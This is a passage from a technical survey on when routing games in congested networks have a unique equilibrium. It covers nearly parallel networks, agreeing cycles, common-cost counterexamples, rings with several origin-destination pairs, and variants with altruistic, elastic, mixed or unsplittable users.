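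That left open the most natural version of the game, in which users of different sizes share a network and everyone on a link faces the same unit cost. Orda and colleagues wrote that this more restricted class of costs might still guarantee uniqueness. Richman and Shimkin later found multiple equilibria with convex unit costs that still differed between users. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses raised the common-cost question again in 2006, and Bhaskar and colleagues answered it in 2009 with the first examples of multiple equilibria under common costs. In July 2026, Harks characterised which classes of common costs, if closed under rescaling and the addition of constants, guarantee a unique equilibrium in every directed network.

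## 2005 to 2015: which network shapes guarantee uniqueness

Parallel links have a single equilibrium for all costs that satisfy the 1993 assumptions, but the four-node network of the 1993 counterexample can have two. Richman and Shimkin use the term "topological uniqueness" for networks whose shape alone guarantees a single equilibrium, for every number of users, every set of demands and every choice of admissible costs. Which networks have this property depends on whether users may face different unit costs on the same link. Researchers settled the case of user-specific costs first.

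### Several classes of infinitesimal users

Beckmann's programme requires all infinitesimal users of a link to face the same unit cost. In practice, congestion may delay a lorry more than a car, and some travellers mind a delay more than others. Users with the same costs form a *class*, and Tᵢₗ(fₗ) is class i's unit cost on link l. In a multi-class Wardrop equilibrium, every class uses only the routes with the lowest cost for that class.

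Some differences between classes are harmless. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, proves that the link totals are unique in every network if the classes' costs differ only by constants, such as tolls. To see why, compare two equilibria with class flows x and x′ and link totals f and f′. Adding the variational inequalities for class i gives

Σₗ (Tᵢₗ(f′ₗ) − Tᵢₗ(fₗ))·(x′ᵢₗ − xᵢₗ) ≤ 0.

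The constants cancel in the first bracket, so it is the same for every class. Summing over classes turns the second bracket into f′ₗ − fₗ. Because costs are strictly increasing, the totals must then be equal.

If the classes also differ in how strongly congestion affects them, there can be several equilibria. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two parallel links a₁ and a₂ lead from the source to a middle node, two parallel links b₁ and b₂ lead from there to the destination, and a fifth link runs directly from the source to the destination. The table below gives the costs, rescaled to 7 units of traffic. An empty cell means the link is too costly for the class to use.

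| Class | Traffic | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | 6 + 3f | | 3f | | 6f |
| II | 2 | 8f | | | f | 6f |
| III | 2 | | f | 8f | | 6f |

In one equilibrium, class I takes the direct link, classes II and III go through the middle node, and every user's cost is 18. In another, class I goes through the middle node, classes II and III take the direct link, and every user's cost is 24. Classes II and III are very sensitive to class I's traffic on a₁ and b₁, so they avoid those links when class I uses them. Their combined 4 units then slow the direct link enough to keep class I off it.

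All users are indifferent between their two options here, so mixtures of the two equilibria are also equilibria. With slightly different coefficients, there are two separate equilibria, and in each everybody strictly prefers their own route. The example also produces a version of Braess's paradox, in which lowering a link's cost makes everybody worse off. If the constant 6 on a₁ is any higher, only the equilibrium with cost 18 remains. If it is lower but still positive, the only equilibrium costs everybody more than 18.

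A network's shape can guarantee uniqueness only if link costs strictly increase with congestion. A class unaffected by congestion can choose any of its lowest-cost routes, and each choice may impose different costs on the other classes, even on parallel links.

### Nearly parallel networks

Milchtaich's theorem covers networks with a common source and destination in which every link lies on some route between them. Links may carry traffic both ways, with a separate flow and cost for each direction. The link totals are unique for all strictly increasing user-specific costs exactly when the network is "nearly parallel" or consists of nearly parallel networks in series.

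Bhaskar and colleagues have the easiest description of these networks. Take two nodes, called "hubs", and join them by any number of separate paths. The source and destination can be anywhere on the result:

- If both are at hubs, the network consists of parallel links.
- If one is at a hub and the other is inside a path, there are two possible networks, depending on which is where.
- Both can be inside the same path.
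- They can be inside different paths. With three paths, this gives the Wheatstone bridge, the network usually used to illustrate Braess's paradox. It has two routes from source to destination and a link that crosses between them.

These are the five basic nearly parallel networks, apart from extra nodes that merely divide a link in two.

Every other network contains at least one of four "forbidden" networks:

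1. two direct links beside a route that starts with a pair of parallel links and ends with a single link;
2. the same network with source and destination exchanged;
3. one direct link beside two pairs of parallel links in series, as in the example above;
4. the same as 3, with a single link between the two pairs.

The first three have the same shape, a triangle with two sides doubled, and differ only in where the source and destination are. Contracting the link between the pairs turns the fourth into the third.

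Milchtaich shows by construction that a network that is not a series connection either is nearly parallel or contains one of the four forbidden networks. If such a network has more than one link, it contains two routes with no intermediate node in common, and these form a nearly parallel network. Milchtaich then takes the largest nearly parallel network inside the original one. If it leaves anything out, some route makes a detour through the missing part. Adding the detour gives a network that is no longer nearly parallel, and checking every place where the detour could start and end shows that this larger network always contains one of the forbidden four.

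To show that every network containing a forbidden one can have several equilibria, Milchtaich starts with two equilibria on the forbidden network in which all users strictly prefer their routes. Three operations are enough to build the larger network. Splitting a link in two preserves both equilibria if each half gets half the cost. Adding a link between existing nodes preserves them if its cost is high enough that nobody uses it. The third operation moves some of the links at a terminal (the source or destination) to a new node and joins that node to the terminal by a new link. This adds a cost to some routes but not others, so it could upset an equilibrium in which users were indifferent between routes. Because users strictly prefer their routes in both starting equilibria, nobody switches if the added cost is small enough.

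The other direction only requires proving uniqueness for the bridge with any number of crossing links, because the other four basic networks reduce to it. Milchtaich proves this by comparing at length how traffic changes around the two hubs. Agreeing cycles, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2009, make the proof much shorter.

### The same networks for users of finite size

Richman and Shimkin proved in 2007 that the same networks guarantee uniqueness for users of finite size. Their proof allows costs to differ between users and assumes, as Orda and colleagues did, that a user's marginal cost on a link strictly increases in both the user's own flow and the link's total flow. In nearly parallel networks, each user's equilibrium flow on every link is unique. For every other network with a common source and destination, some choice of users and costs produces at least two equilibria.

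Milchtaich's counterexamples do not carry over directly, because a finite-size user's marginal cost includes a term for its own flow. Richman and Shimkin therefore constructed new ones with three users. The one for the third forbidden network uses the function g_c, where g_c(f) = f up to f = c and

g_c(f) = (e^(3(f − c)) + 3c − 1)/3

beyond it. The two pieces have the same value and slope at c.

| User | Demand | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Direct link |
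|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2f | | 2f | | g₆(f) |
| 2 | 4 | g₄(f) | | | f | 6f |
| 3 | 4 | | f | g₄(f) | | 6f |

If user 1 takes the direct link and the others go through the middle node, user 1's marginal cost is 12 on its own route and 16 on the alternative. Users 2 and 3 each have a marginal cost of 16 on their own route and 36 on the direct link, so no user gains by moving any flow.

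If all three users switch routes, user 1's marginal cost is 48 on its new route and about 140 on the direct link, while users 2 and 3 each have a marginal cost of 72 on the direct link and about 138 on the alternative. This is also an equilibrium, but the users' total costs rise from 36, 32 and 32 to 144, 192 and 192.

The exponential growth keeps users on the busy routes in the second equilibrium. A user that sends all its flow on one route has an own-flow term in its marginal cost there but none on the route it doesn't use, so it will move flow to that other route unless the unit cost there is much higher.

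Richman and Shimkin also translate a multi-class Wardrop equilibrium into a game with one finite-size user per class. They give that user the link cost

∫₀^xᵢₗ Tᵢₗ(fₗ − xᵢₗ + z) dz.

If the user adds a little flow to a link while the others keep theirs fixed, fₗ − xᵢₗ does not change, so the user's marginal cost is Tᵢₗ(fₗ), the class's unit cost. The user's Kuhn-Tucker conditions are therefore the class's Wardrop conditions. Richman and Shimkin use this to prove that the total flow on each link is unique in nearly parallel networks with any mixture of large and infinitesimal users.

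### Agreeing cycles

All these uniqueness results compare two equilibria, and in a general network each user's flows in the two differ by a circulation. An *agreeing cycle* for a user is a cycle along which the user's own change never opposes the change in the link totals. The cycle may run along a link or against its direction:

- where it runs along a link, the user sends more than before and the link total has not fallen;
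- where it runs against a link, the user sends less than before and the link total has not risen.

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that no user can have an agreeing cycle between two equilibria. They do this by comparing the marginal costs of routes that meet the cycle, but the argument is shorter with the node multipliers from the proof for identical users.

As in that proof, let D(v) be user i's new multiplier at node v minus its old one. Suppose user i has an agreeing cycle, and take a link l from u to v on it. If the cycle runs along the link, user i has flow there in the new equilibrium. The new Kuhn-Tucker condition is then an equality, while the old one may be an inequality, so

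D(v) − D(u) ≥ mᵢₗ(x′ᵢₗ, f′ₗ) − mᵢₗ(xᵢₗ, fₗ) > 0.

The last step holds because own flow has risen and the total has not fallen.

If the cycle runs against the link, from v to u, the same comparison with old and new swapped gives D(u) higher than D(v). D would therefore rise all the way around the cycle, which is the same contradiction as for identical users.

The proof requires that each user's marginal cost on a link rise strictly with that user's own flow and not fall as the link's total flow rises. Because the proof doesn't compare one user with another, users can have different cost functions, sources and destinations.

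Bhaskar and colleagues state the lemma for all common costs that are non-decreasing and strictly semi-convex, but their proof, like the parallel-link proof, fails for some of these costs, such as the concave cost T(f) = f/(1 + f). The common-cost counterexamples below avoid this problem because their unit costs are strictly increasing and convex.

On parallel links, an agreeing cycle is simply the pair of links in Harks's short proof of the 1993 theorem.

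The same pair exists in every network that consists of paths between two hubs. Flow from one hub towards the other counts as positive, and flow the opposite way as negative. The change in a user's flow between the two equilibria is then the same on every link of a path, even if the user's source or destination is on that path, because the user's demand is the same in both equilibria. The user's changes over all the paths add up to zero.

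Harks's argument therefore applies with paths in place of links. If two equilibria differed, some user would send more over a path whose total flow did not fall and less over another whose total flow did not rise. The first path followed by the second in reverse would form an agreeing cycle, which is impossible, so the equilibria must coincide.

This argument proves uniqueness for nearly parallel networks, even when each user has its own source and destination. For infinitesimal classes, the marginal cost Tᵢₗ(fₗ) depends only on the link's total flow, so D rises strictly only on links whose total has changed. If any total has changed, there is still a cycle that includes a path on which the total has risen. This gives the same contradiction, so the link totals are unique.

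### Common costs: three results

One might expect uniqueness to hold in more networks if all users of a link face the same unit cost. Bhaskar and colleagues give three results for this case, each for a different number of user *types*. Two users are of the same type if they have the same source, destination and demand.

| Users | Networks with a unique equilibrium | Sources and destinations |
|---|---|---|
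| Two users | Generalised series-parallel | Any |
| Any number of users, two types | Series-parallel | The same for everybody |
| Any number of users, more than two types | Generalised nearly parallel | Any |

A *series-parallel* network starts as a single link from source to destination and is built up by two operations, duplicating a link and splitting a link in two. A *generalised series-parallel* network may also have dead ends, and its source and destination can be anywhere. The generalised series-parallel networks are exactly those without a K₄ minor. K₄ has four nodes with a link between every pair, and a network has it as a *minor* if deleting and contracting links can produce it. A *generalised nearly parallel* network consists of hub networks joined at single nodes in a tree-like arrangement. Equivalently, it is a network that does not have the triangle with two doubled sides as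 a minor.

Bhaskar and colleagues present all three results as exact. For two users and for more than two types, this means every other shape has several equilibria for some choice of link directions, sources, destinations, demands and costs. Fixing the link directions can still guarantee uniqueness in such a network. For example, Richman and Shimkin point out that in the first forbidden network, if one of the pair of links at the source points back into the source, nobody uses that link and only parallel routes remain.

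The result for two users holds because any two circulations on a generalised series-parallel network, not both zero, include an agreeing cycle for one of the users. The proof builds the network one operation at a time. Splitting a link or adding a dead end does not affect the cycles, so only duplicating a link needs a substantial argument.

Suppose the last operation produced two links, e and e′, between the same nodes. We merge them into one link and add each user's changes in flow on the two. If the merged network has no changes, traffic has only moved between e and e′, and the user who moved more has an agreeing cycle on these two links. Otherwise the merged network has an agreeing cycle, say for user 1. If this cycle uses the merged link, then in the cycle's direction, user 1's combined change on e and e′ is positive, and the change in total flow on the two links is not negative.

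If user 1 sends more over e or e′ and the total there has not fallen, that link can take the merged link's place in the cycle. Otherwise, user 1 sends more over one of them, say e, but the total on e has fallen, so user 2 must have cut its flow there. The total on e′ must have risen, and user 1 does not send more over it, so user 2 must. Going along e′ and back along e is therefore an agreeing cycle for user 2. With three users, one could have cut its flow on e while another increased its flow on e′, and neither would necessarily have an agreeing cycle.

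For two types, Bhaskar and colleagues first show that users of the same type have identical flows at equilibrium. Each type's users therefore change their flows in the same way, so the two types behave like two large users and the previous argument applies. The proof that these flows are identical extends Orda and colleagues' ordering of users by demand, which applied to parallel links, to series-parallel networks with common costs.

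This result is not an equivalence, although the paper's introduction states it as one. The Wheatstone bridge is not series-parallel between its source and destination, but it is nearly parallel, so it has a unique equilibrium for any number of types. The restriction to series-parallel networks is also unnecessary. The 1993 argument for identical users, applied within a single equilibrium, shows that users of the same type have identical flows in any network, whoever else uses it. Two types therefore have a unique equilibrium in every generalised series-parallel network, even with different sources and destinations. The two-user counterexample shows that no larger class of networks guarantees uniqueness, so two types, like two users, are guaranteed a unique equilibrium exactly when the network has no K₄ minor.

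The results for two users and for more than two types also hold with user-specific costs, so requiring all users to face the same costs does not enlarge the class of networks that guarantee uniqueness in either case. The full version of the paper appeared in a journal as *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (2014).

### Two equilibria with common costs

The counterexample for two users has the same six links as the one from 1993, but both users now face the same unit cost on each link. They send 1,425.42125 and 285.42125 units from node 1 to node 4. The table gives their flows in the two equilibria, A and B.

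| Link | Unit cost | User 1 in A | User 2 in A | Total in A | User 1 in B | User 2 in B | Total in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | h(f) | 500 | 100 | 600 | 504 | 95 | 599 |
| 1→3 | 670 + 0.02f | 500 | 0 | 500 | 504 | 0 | 504 |
| 1→4 | k(f) | 425.42 | 185.42 | 610.84 | 417.42 | 190.42 | 607.84 |
| 2→3 | 208 + 0.06f | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 2→4 | 670 + 0.02f | 500 | 0 | 500 | 504 | 0 | 504 |
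| 3→4 | h(f) | 500 | 100 | 600 | 504 | 95 | 599 |

Each of the functions h and k consists of two straight lines that meet at a bend:

- h(f) = 293.1103 + 0.1694f below about 599.34, and 65 + 0.55f above it;
- k(f) = 585.8053 + 0.569915f below about 609.34, and 323.7362 + f above it.

User 1 splits its traffic between the direct link, the route through node 2 and the route through node 3. User 2 uses the direct link and the route through both nodes. In A, for example, user 1's marginal cost is 395 + 500 × 0.55 = 670 on 1→2 and 680 + 500 × 0.02 = 690 on 2→4, so its marginal cost on the route through node 2 is 1,360.

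| Route | User 1 in A | User 2 in A | User 1 in B | User 2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2→4 or 1→3→4 | 1,360 | 1,130 | 1,170.12 | 1,090.75 |
| 1→2→3→4 | 1,554 | 1,120 | 1,173.62 | 1,040.75 |
| 1→4 | 1,360 | 1,120 | 1,170.12 | 1,040.75 |

Both flows are equilibria because each user has the same marginal cost on all the routes it uses and a higher one on the routes it avoids. In B, user 1's marginal cost on the longest route is only slightly higher than on the routes it uses. Both users have lower total costs in B, by about 0.01% for user 1 and 0.3% for user 2.

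Bhaskar and colleagues began with changes in flow that contain no agreeing cycle. From A to B, user 1 moves 8 units off the direct link, 4 to the route through node 2 and 4 to the route through node 3. User 2 moves 5 units from the longest route to the direct link. The only possible agreeing cycles go along one of these routes and back along another. Neither of user 1's cycles agrees, because user 1 sends more over 1→2 or 3→4 while the total flow on that link falls by 1. User 2's cycle doesn't agree either, because user 2 sends more over the direct link while the total flow on it falls by 3.

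They then looked for link costs that fit both equilibria. On each link, the equilibria depend only on the unit cost and its slope at the two totals, so a unit cost made of two straight lines is enough. Rounding off the bends would make the costs smooth without affecting either equilibrium.

The bends are very sharp, with the slope of h more than tripling as the total rises from 599 to 600. A cost of the form a·f^p + b, with a and p positive, would need a p of about 700 to do the same. The slope of k rises by about 75% between its two totals, which would need a p of about 115. The designers chose this example for ease of construction, and it does not show how steep costs must be before a second equilibrium becomes possible. Bhaskar and colleagues needed strongly curved costs because earlier work had proved uniqueness in every network for polynomials of degree at most three.

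The example extends to every network with a K₄ minor. Each node of K₄ has only three links, so such a network contains a copy of K₄ in which paths may replace single links. Dividing each original link's cost evenly among the links of its replacement path, and making all other links too costly to use, preserves both equilibria.

For three types of user, Bhaskar and colleagues use the third forbidden network with 200 users. 198 of them have a demand of about 2.06 million each, and the other two have demands of about 2.41 million and 5.12 million. Almost all of the 414 million units take the direct link, and the total flow on that link differs by only 8 units between the two equilibria. The slope of the link's cost rises by less than 0.2%, but each user's marginal cost includes the slope multiplied by that user's own flow. With flows in the millions, this small increase changes marginal costs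 by several units. Having 198 identical users gave Bhaskar and colleagues more freedom in choosing the changes in flow.

### Several sources and destinations

The results of Milchtaich and of Richman and Shimkin assume a common source and destination. For user-specific costs, Milchtaich suggests removing this restriction by connecting all the sources to one artificial source and all the destinations to one artificial destination, with costs on the new links high enough to keep users off links that are not meant for them. If the enlarged network guarantees uniqueness, so does the original. The converse is false, because the artificial links can create a forbidden network where the original had none.

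Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The Uniqueness Property for Networks with Several Origin-Destination Pairs*, determine which rings guarantee uniqueness with infinitesimal users and user-specific costs. Every section of the ring carries traffic in both directions, with a separate cost for each direction, and each user can travel clockwise or anticlockwise. The link totals at equilibrium are unique for all strictly increasing costs exactly when each directed link belongs to the routes of at most two source-destination pairs.

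To see why two pairs per link is the limit, suppose that between one equilibrium and another, the users of pair 1 have on balance switched to clockwise. On links that only pair 1 uses, this raises the cost of going clockwise and lowers the cost of going anticlockwise. Users would therefore switch only if costs moved in favour of clockwise on some link that pair 1 shares with another pair, say pair 2, and that requires even more users of pair 2 to have switched the other way. By the same reasoning, pair 2 shares a link with a pair whose users have switched in still greater numbers. This cannot continue, because the number of pairs is finite. (If a user switched with no change in either route's cost, the total traffic on the links concerned has not changed.) With three pairs on a link, two of them can jointly outweigh the first even though each has switched by less, so the numbers need not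 keep growing.

A ring with at most two pairs always has unique link totals. With five or more pairs, uniqueness always fails for some costs, because at least three pairs must use some section of the ring in the same direction. This happens because each pair's two routes together cover every section once, in one direction or the other. All the rings that guarantee uniqueness come from nine basic ones by simple operations.

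Meunier and Pradeau's smallest counterexample is a triangle with corners u, v and w. Class 1 has 1.5 units going from u to v. Class 2 has 1 unit going from u to w and 1 unit going from w to v.

| Link | Class 1's cost | Class 2's cost | Total if everybody goes direct | Total if everybody takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u→v | 24f + 7 | f + 26 | 1.5 | 2 |
| u→w | f | 22f | 1 | 1.5 |
| w→v | f + 48 | 22f | 1 | 1.5 |
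| w→u | | f | 0 | 1 |
| v→w | | f | 0 | 1 |

If everybody takes the direct link to their destination, class 1's cost is 43, compared with 50 for the detour through w, and class 2's cost is 22, compared with 27.5 for the detour. If everybody takes the detour, class 1's cost is 51, compared with 55 for the direct link, and class 2's cost is 29, compared with 33. Both are equilibria, but everybody is worse off in the second, where they take detours because other people's detours have congested the direct links.

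This is consistent with the uniqueness results for hub networks, even though a ring is two paths between two hubs, because Bhaskar and colleagues count each one-way link separately. A triangle with one link per side has a unique equilibrium. But in Meunier and Pradeau's model every side has two links, one for each direction, so the network contains the triangle with two doubled sides.

Very few two-way networks therefore guarantee uniqueness for every choice of sources and destinations. Meunier and Pradeau prove that a network does so exactly when it has no cycle through three or more nodes, meaning that it is a tree in which some links may be replaced by parallel links. When the sources and destinations are fixed, if a ring lacks the uniqueness property, so does every network that contains it as a minor, because the ring's two equilibria can be strict and therefore remain when low-cost links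 are added. Meunier and Pradeau did not find a complete characterisation for this case, and they give an example of a network that neither their methods nor Milchtaich's can settle.

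## 1988 to 2025: uniqueness when the users or the link costs change

On parallel links, the equilibrium is unique for selfish users who have fixed demands, can split them freely, and are affected by others only through the total flow on each link. Researchers have varied each of these conditions and often found that the equilibrium is still unique. Where it is not, the 1993 proof usually shows why. Step 1 of that proof states the Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Step 2 compares two equilibria and shows that if a link's total flow is higher in the second and a user's multiplier is not, the user sends no more over that link in the second than in the first. Steps 3, 4 and 5 then show that the two equilibria have the same link totals, multipliers and user flows.

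### Users who decide how much to send

Many users send less when the network is congested. In a model with elastic demand, user i chooses both its demand dᵢ and its routes to minimise its routing cost minus Uᵢ(dᵢ), the utility it gains from the traffic it sends.

Shimkin describes a way to turn this into a game with fixed demands. Choose a Dᵢ larger than anything user i would want to send, and add a private link that absorbs the difference yᵢ = Dᵢ − dᵢ. The cost of the private link is the utility that the user forgoes,

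Uᵢ(Dᵢ) − Uᵢ(Dᵢ − yᵢ),

so its marginal cost is Uᵢ′(Dᵢ − yᵢ). This rises with yᵢ if the utility is strictly concave, which means that each extra unit of traffic is worth less to the user than the one before. (The survey has "convex" here, which must be a slip.) All other users face a prohibitive cost on the private link. The result is a game on parallel links with user-specific costs, so all five steps of the proof hold. The equilibrium determines how much each user sends as well as where it sends it.

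In the running example, the unit costs are 1 + f and 6 + f. Suppose two users each gain 11d − d²/2 from sending d units. With Dᵢ = 5, the private link has marginal cost 6 + y when it carries y units. At equilibrium each user sends 7/3 units over the first link, 2/3 over the second and 2 over its private link, and its marginal cost is 8 on all three.

If every unit of traffic is worth the same amount vᵢ to user i, the private link has a constant marginal cost. The 1993 theorem does not allow this, but the proof becomes shorter. If Dᵢ is large enough, user i always leaves some flow on its private link, so user i's multiplier is vᵢ in every equilibrium. If the total flow on some shared link were higher in one equilibrium than in another, then by step 2 no user would send more over that link, a contradiction. The totals are therefore equal, and step 2 then implies that each user's flows are equal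 too.

In larger networks, adding the private links changes the network's shape. Equilibrium is unique on the Wheatstone bridge when demands are fixed, but adding a direct link from source to destination turns the bridge into the four-node network of the 1993 counterexample. That counterexample does not directly apply here, because both its users share the direct link, but the theorem for the bridge no longer covers the enlarged network.

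### Large and infinitesimal users together

Some networks have both large and infinitesimal users, as when freight companies share roads with private drivers. At a *mixed equilibrium*, no large user can lower its cost by rerouting, and every infinitesimal user takes a route with the lowest unit cost. According to *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games* (Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi, 2008), Harker introduced the concept in 1988, proved that such an equilibrium exists, described it by variational inequalities and gave conditions for uniqueness. In 2002 Boulogne, Altman, Pourtallier and Kameda gave further conditions and applied the concept to parallel links and to load balancing between computers.

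Richman and Shimkin's reduction, which replaces each class of infinitesimal users with one large user, also covers this mixed game. The replacement user's marginal cost does not depend on its own flow, so step 5 fails for that user, while the earlier steps still hold on parallel links. The link totals and the original large users' flows are therefore unique, but the classes may be able to share the links in more than one way.

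Suppose the running example has 7 units of traffic, of which 1 belongs to a large user, 3 to cars and 3 to vans, where each car and van is infinitesimal. As before, the first link carries 6 units and the second carries 1, both at a cost of 7 per unit. The link costs also have equal slopes at these loads, so the large user sends exactly half a unit over each link. Cars and vans together send the other half unit on the second link, in any proportion.

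The large user does not affect the total flow on either link here, because the small users offset whatever it does. This changes when its demand exceeds 2 of the 7 units. It then sends more than 1 unit over the second link, which makes that link's cost higher than the first's, and all the small users stay on the first.

The reduction needs a finite number of classes. At Milchtaich's suggestion, Richman and Shimkin also built a model in which every driver can have a different cost function. User i has a size rᵢ, which is zero for an infinitesimal user, and chooses the fraction φᵢₗ of its traffic to send over link l. For each unit of its traffic, the user's cost on the link is φᵢₗ·Tₗ(fₗ), and the derivative with respect to the fraction is

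Tₗ(fₗ) + rᵢφᵢₗ·Tₗ′(fₗ).

For a large user, rᵢφᵢₗ is its own flow, so this is the usual marginal cost. For an infinitesimal user, the second term is zero, which leaves the unit cost. The uniqueness proof is the same as before, with integrals over the population instead of sums over users. Its conclusions hold for all users except possibly a group with no traffic and no effect on anyone else.

### Partly altruistic users

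Azad and colleagues studied users who care about one another's costs. Each user minimises a weighted average of all the users' costs. With two users, suppose user 1 gives weight α to user 2's cost and 1 − α to its own. If x is user 1's flow on a link and f the total, the link contributes

((1 − α)x + α(f − x))·T(f)

to what user 1 minimises. Its marginal cost is

(1 − α)·T(f) + (αf + (1 − 2α)x)·T′(f).

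As step 2 requires, this depends only on the user's own flow and the total, and it rises with the total. Its response to own flow depends on the sign of 1 − 2α:

- If α is below one half, marginal cost strictly increases in own flow and the whole proof works. Azad and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium on parallel links is unique when every user gives less than half the weight to others.
- If α is exactly one half for both users, own flow drops out. Both users then minimise half of their combined cost, so the link totals are unique but the division between users is not.
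- If α is above one half, marginal cost falls as own flow rises with the total fixed. The inequalities in step 2 then lead to the opposite conclusion about own flow, and the proof breaks down.

A user who cares mostly about the other's cost tries to avoid sharing links with the other, and there can be several ways to do this. Suppose there are two parallel links with T(f) = f, users with demands of 1 and 2, and α = 0.8 for both users. The marginal cost is f − 0.6x. If both users split their traffic evenly, each link carries 1.5 units and neither user wants to change.

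But the users can also take one link each. The smaller user has a marginal cost of 0.4 on its own link and 2 on the other, and the larger user has 0.8 on its own link and 1 on the other, so this is another equilibrium, with totals of 1 and 2. Swapping the links gives a third equilibrium.

Azad and colleagues found the same pattern numerically, with three equilibria for some values of α and one for others. They also give an exact example in which one altruistic large user and many selfish infinitesimal users share two links with identical queues. The large user has demand r, and the small users together also have demand r. It is always an equilibrium for both to split their demand evenly between the links. Once α reaches one half, it is also an equilibrium for the large user to take one link and the small users the other. With r = 1, capacities of 2 and α = 0.6, for example, the large user's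 marginal cost is 0.8 on its own link and 1 on the small users' link. The total flow on each link is the same in all these equilibria, but the users' individual flows differ.

Azad and colleagues' other uniqueness result allows α above one half if all users have the same α. In any network with a common source and destination, there is at most one equilibrium in which every user sends flow over every link in a given set and nobody uses any other link. The proof adds the users' equilibrium conditions to eliminate the individual flows, as in Lee and Cohen's theorem. Azad and colleagues don't exclude α = 1/2, but the theorem is false there because only the total flows are unique.

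### Altruism in a load-balancing network

Several of their examples use a load-balancing network. Two users start at different nodes, each with a direct link to a common destination. Cross links between the starting nodes let each user send traffic over the other's direct link.

Selfish users have a unique equilibrium in this network, even though it doesn't consist of parallel links. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) proves this by turning the game into a parallel-link game. Only one user has a reason to use each cross link, so the cost of crossing depends only on that user's flow and can be added to that user's cost on the other user's direct link. The two direct links then act as parallel links with user-specific costs. The same construction works for any number of users.

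There can be several equilibria when one user is altruistic. In an example from Azad and colleagues, the direct links are queues of capacity 4.1 and the cross links are queues of capacity 10. User 1 has a demand of 2 and puts 93% of the weight on user 2's cost. User 2 has a demand of 1 and is selfish. In one equilibrium, neither user uses the cross links, and their own costs are about 0.95 and 0.32. In the other, user 1 sends all its traffic across and user 2 sends about 90% of its own, which raises their costs to about 1.25 and 0.43. User 1 will not move its traffic back alone, because that would slow down user 2's traffic, which now mostly uses user 1's direct link.

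Azad and Musacchio show that altruism can also help the altruist. In their example, each of two users has a demand of r and a direct link. The link's unit cost is zero until the flow comes within δ of r, then rises linearly to L at a flow of r. Take r = 1, L = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, with a fixed charge of 1 per unit for crossing to the other user's link. If both users stayed on their own links, each would have a cost of 0.1. But each can lower its own link's unit cost sharply by sending a little traffic across, and the other then does the same. At the selfish equilibrium, each sends 0.495 units across and has a cost of 0.595.

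The 1993 theorem does not directly apply to these costs, because they are flat at first instead of strictly increasing. The selfish equilibrium is still unique. No equilibrium has a direct link on the flat part of its cost, because that link's owner would have traffic on the other link and would gain by moving some of it back. A similar check rules out equilibria at the point where the flat part ends.

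If user 1 gives more than half the weight to user 2's cost, then in one equilibrium user 1 keeps all its traffic on its own link and user 2 sends only 0.001 units across. User 1's own cost falls to 0.2 and user 2's to 0.0012. With a higher crossing charge and a steeper rise, user 1's gain from altruism can be arbitrarily large.

Azad and Musacchio measure the benefit of altruism by the altruist's best equilibrium, so this gain is only one possibility. With a weight of 0.6, user 2 can keep any amount between 0.506 and 0.999 on its own link in equilibrium, with user 1 keeping 0.001 more on its own. User 1's cost in these equilibria ranges from 0.2 to about 0.594, almost the selfish level. The equilibria exist because the flow on user 2's link is exactly at the bend in the link's cost function, where the marginal cost jumps. At that point the Kuhn-Tucker conditions only have to hold as inequalities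 on either side of the jump, so a range of flows can satisfy them.

### Traffic that cannot be split

*Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (Altman and Touati, 2015) describes uniqueness as well understood for infinitesimal users and for large users who can split their traffic. Even the simplest game can have several equilibria if large users must each send all their traffic over one route, as when a single lorry carries the whole load.

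Two selfish users with demands of 1 and 2 share the same two links, each with T(f) = f. If each user must send all its traffic over one link, there are two equilibria. In both, the users take different links and have unit costs of 1 and 2. Neither moves, because sharing a link would raise its unit cost to 3. A given link therefore carries 1 unit in one equilibrium and 2 in the other. If the users can split their traffic, the only equilibrium has both splitting evenly, with 1.5 units on each link.

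The proof fails at step 1. When the users are on separate links, the larger user's marginal cost is 4 on its own link and 1 on the other, which violates the Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Moving a small part of its traffic would lower its cost, but it can only move both units together.

Because the links are identical, each user has the same cost in both equilibria. That changes if the second link costs f + 0.5. If the smaller user takes the first link, its total cost is 1 and the larger user's is 5. If the larger user takes the first link, the smaller user's total cost is 1.5 and the larger user's is 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each user prefers the one in which it takes the first link.

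The effect on the totals shrinks as the users get smaller. On two links with T(f) = f, suppose every user has demand d. A user on the busier link gains by moving if the other link's total plus d is less than the busier link's total, so the totals differ by at most d at any equilibrium. With an odd number of users they differ by exactly d, and either link can be the busier one.

An equilibrium may not exist in general networks. Azad and colleagues note that Rosenthal used a kind of potential function in 1973 to prove that an equilibrium exists in a discrete model, but that one may not exist when a user has more than one unit to send.

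### A hard limit on a shared link

A queue's cost rises continuously to infinity as the flow approaches the queue's capacity. Richman and Shimkin require this continuity in their version of the model with infinite costs. A hard limit, such as a cap on the number of lorries a road may carry, is different because the cost can still be low when the flow reaches the limit.

Suppose two users each have a demand of 1. The first link has T(f) = f and can carry at most 1 unit in total, and the second has T(f) = f + 10. Marginal cost never exceeds 2 on the first link and is at least 10 on the second, so both users want as much of the first link as they can get. If user 1 sends a units over the first link and user 2 sends 1 − a, the link is full, so neither can send more over it, and neither wants to send less. Every a between 0 and 1 therefore gives an equilibrium.

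The totals are 1 and 1 in all of them, but user 1's cost is 11 − 10a, which is 1 if it has all of the first link and 11 if it has none. The users' combined cost is always 12, so reducing one user's cost raises the other's by the same amount.

The limit adds a multiplier μᵢ to the Kuhn-Tucker conditions in step 1, so for a user with flow on the full link, marginal cost plus μᵢ equals λᵢ. The multiplier is like a toll, but it can differ between users and between equilibria. In the example, μ₁ = 11 − 2a and μ₂ = 9 + 2a. Step 2 then fails because a user's own flow and the link's total flow no longer determine the user's marginal cost plus μᵢ.

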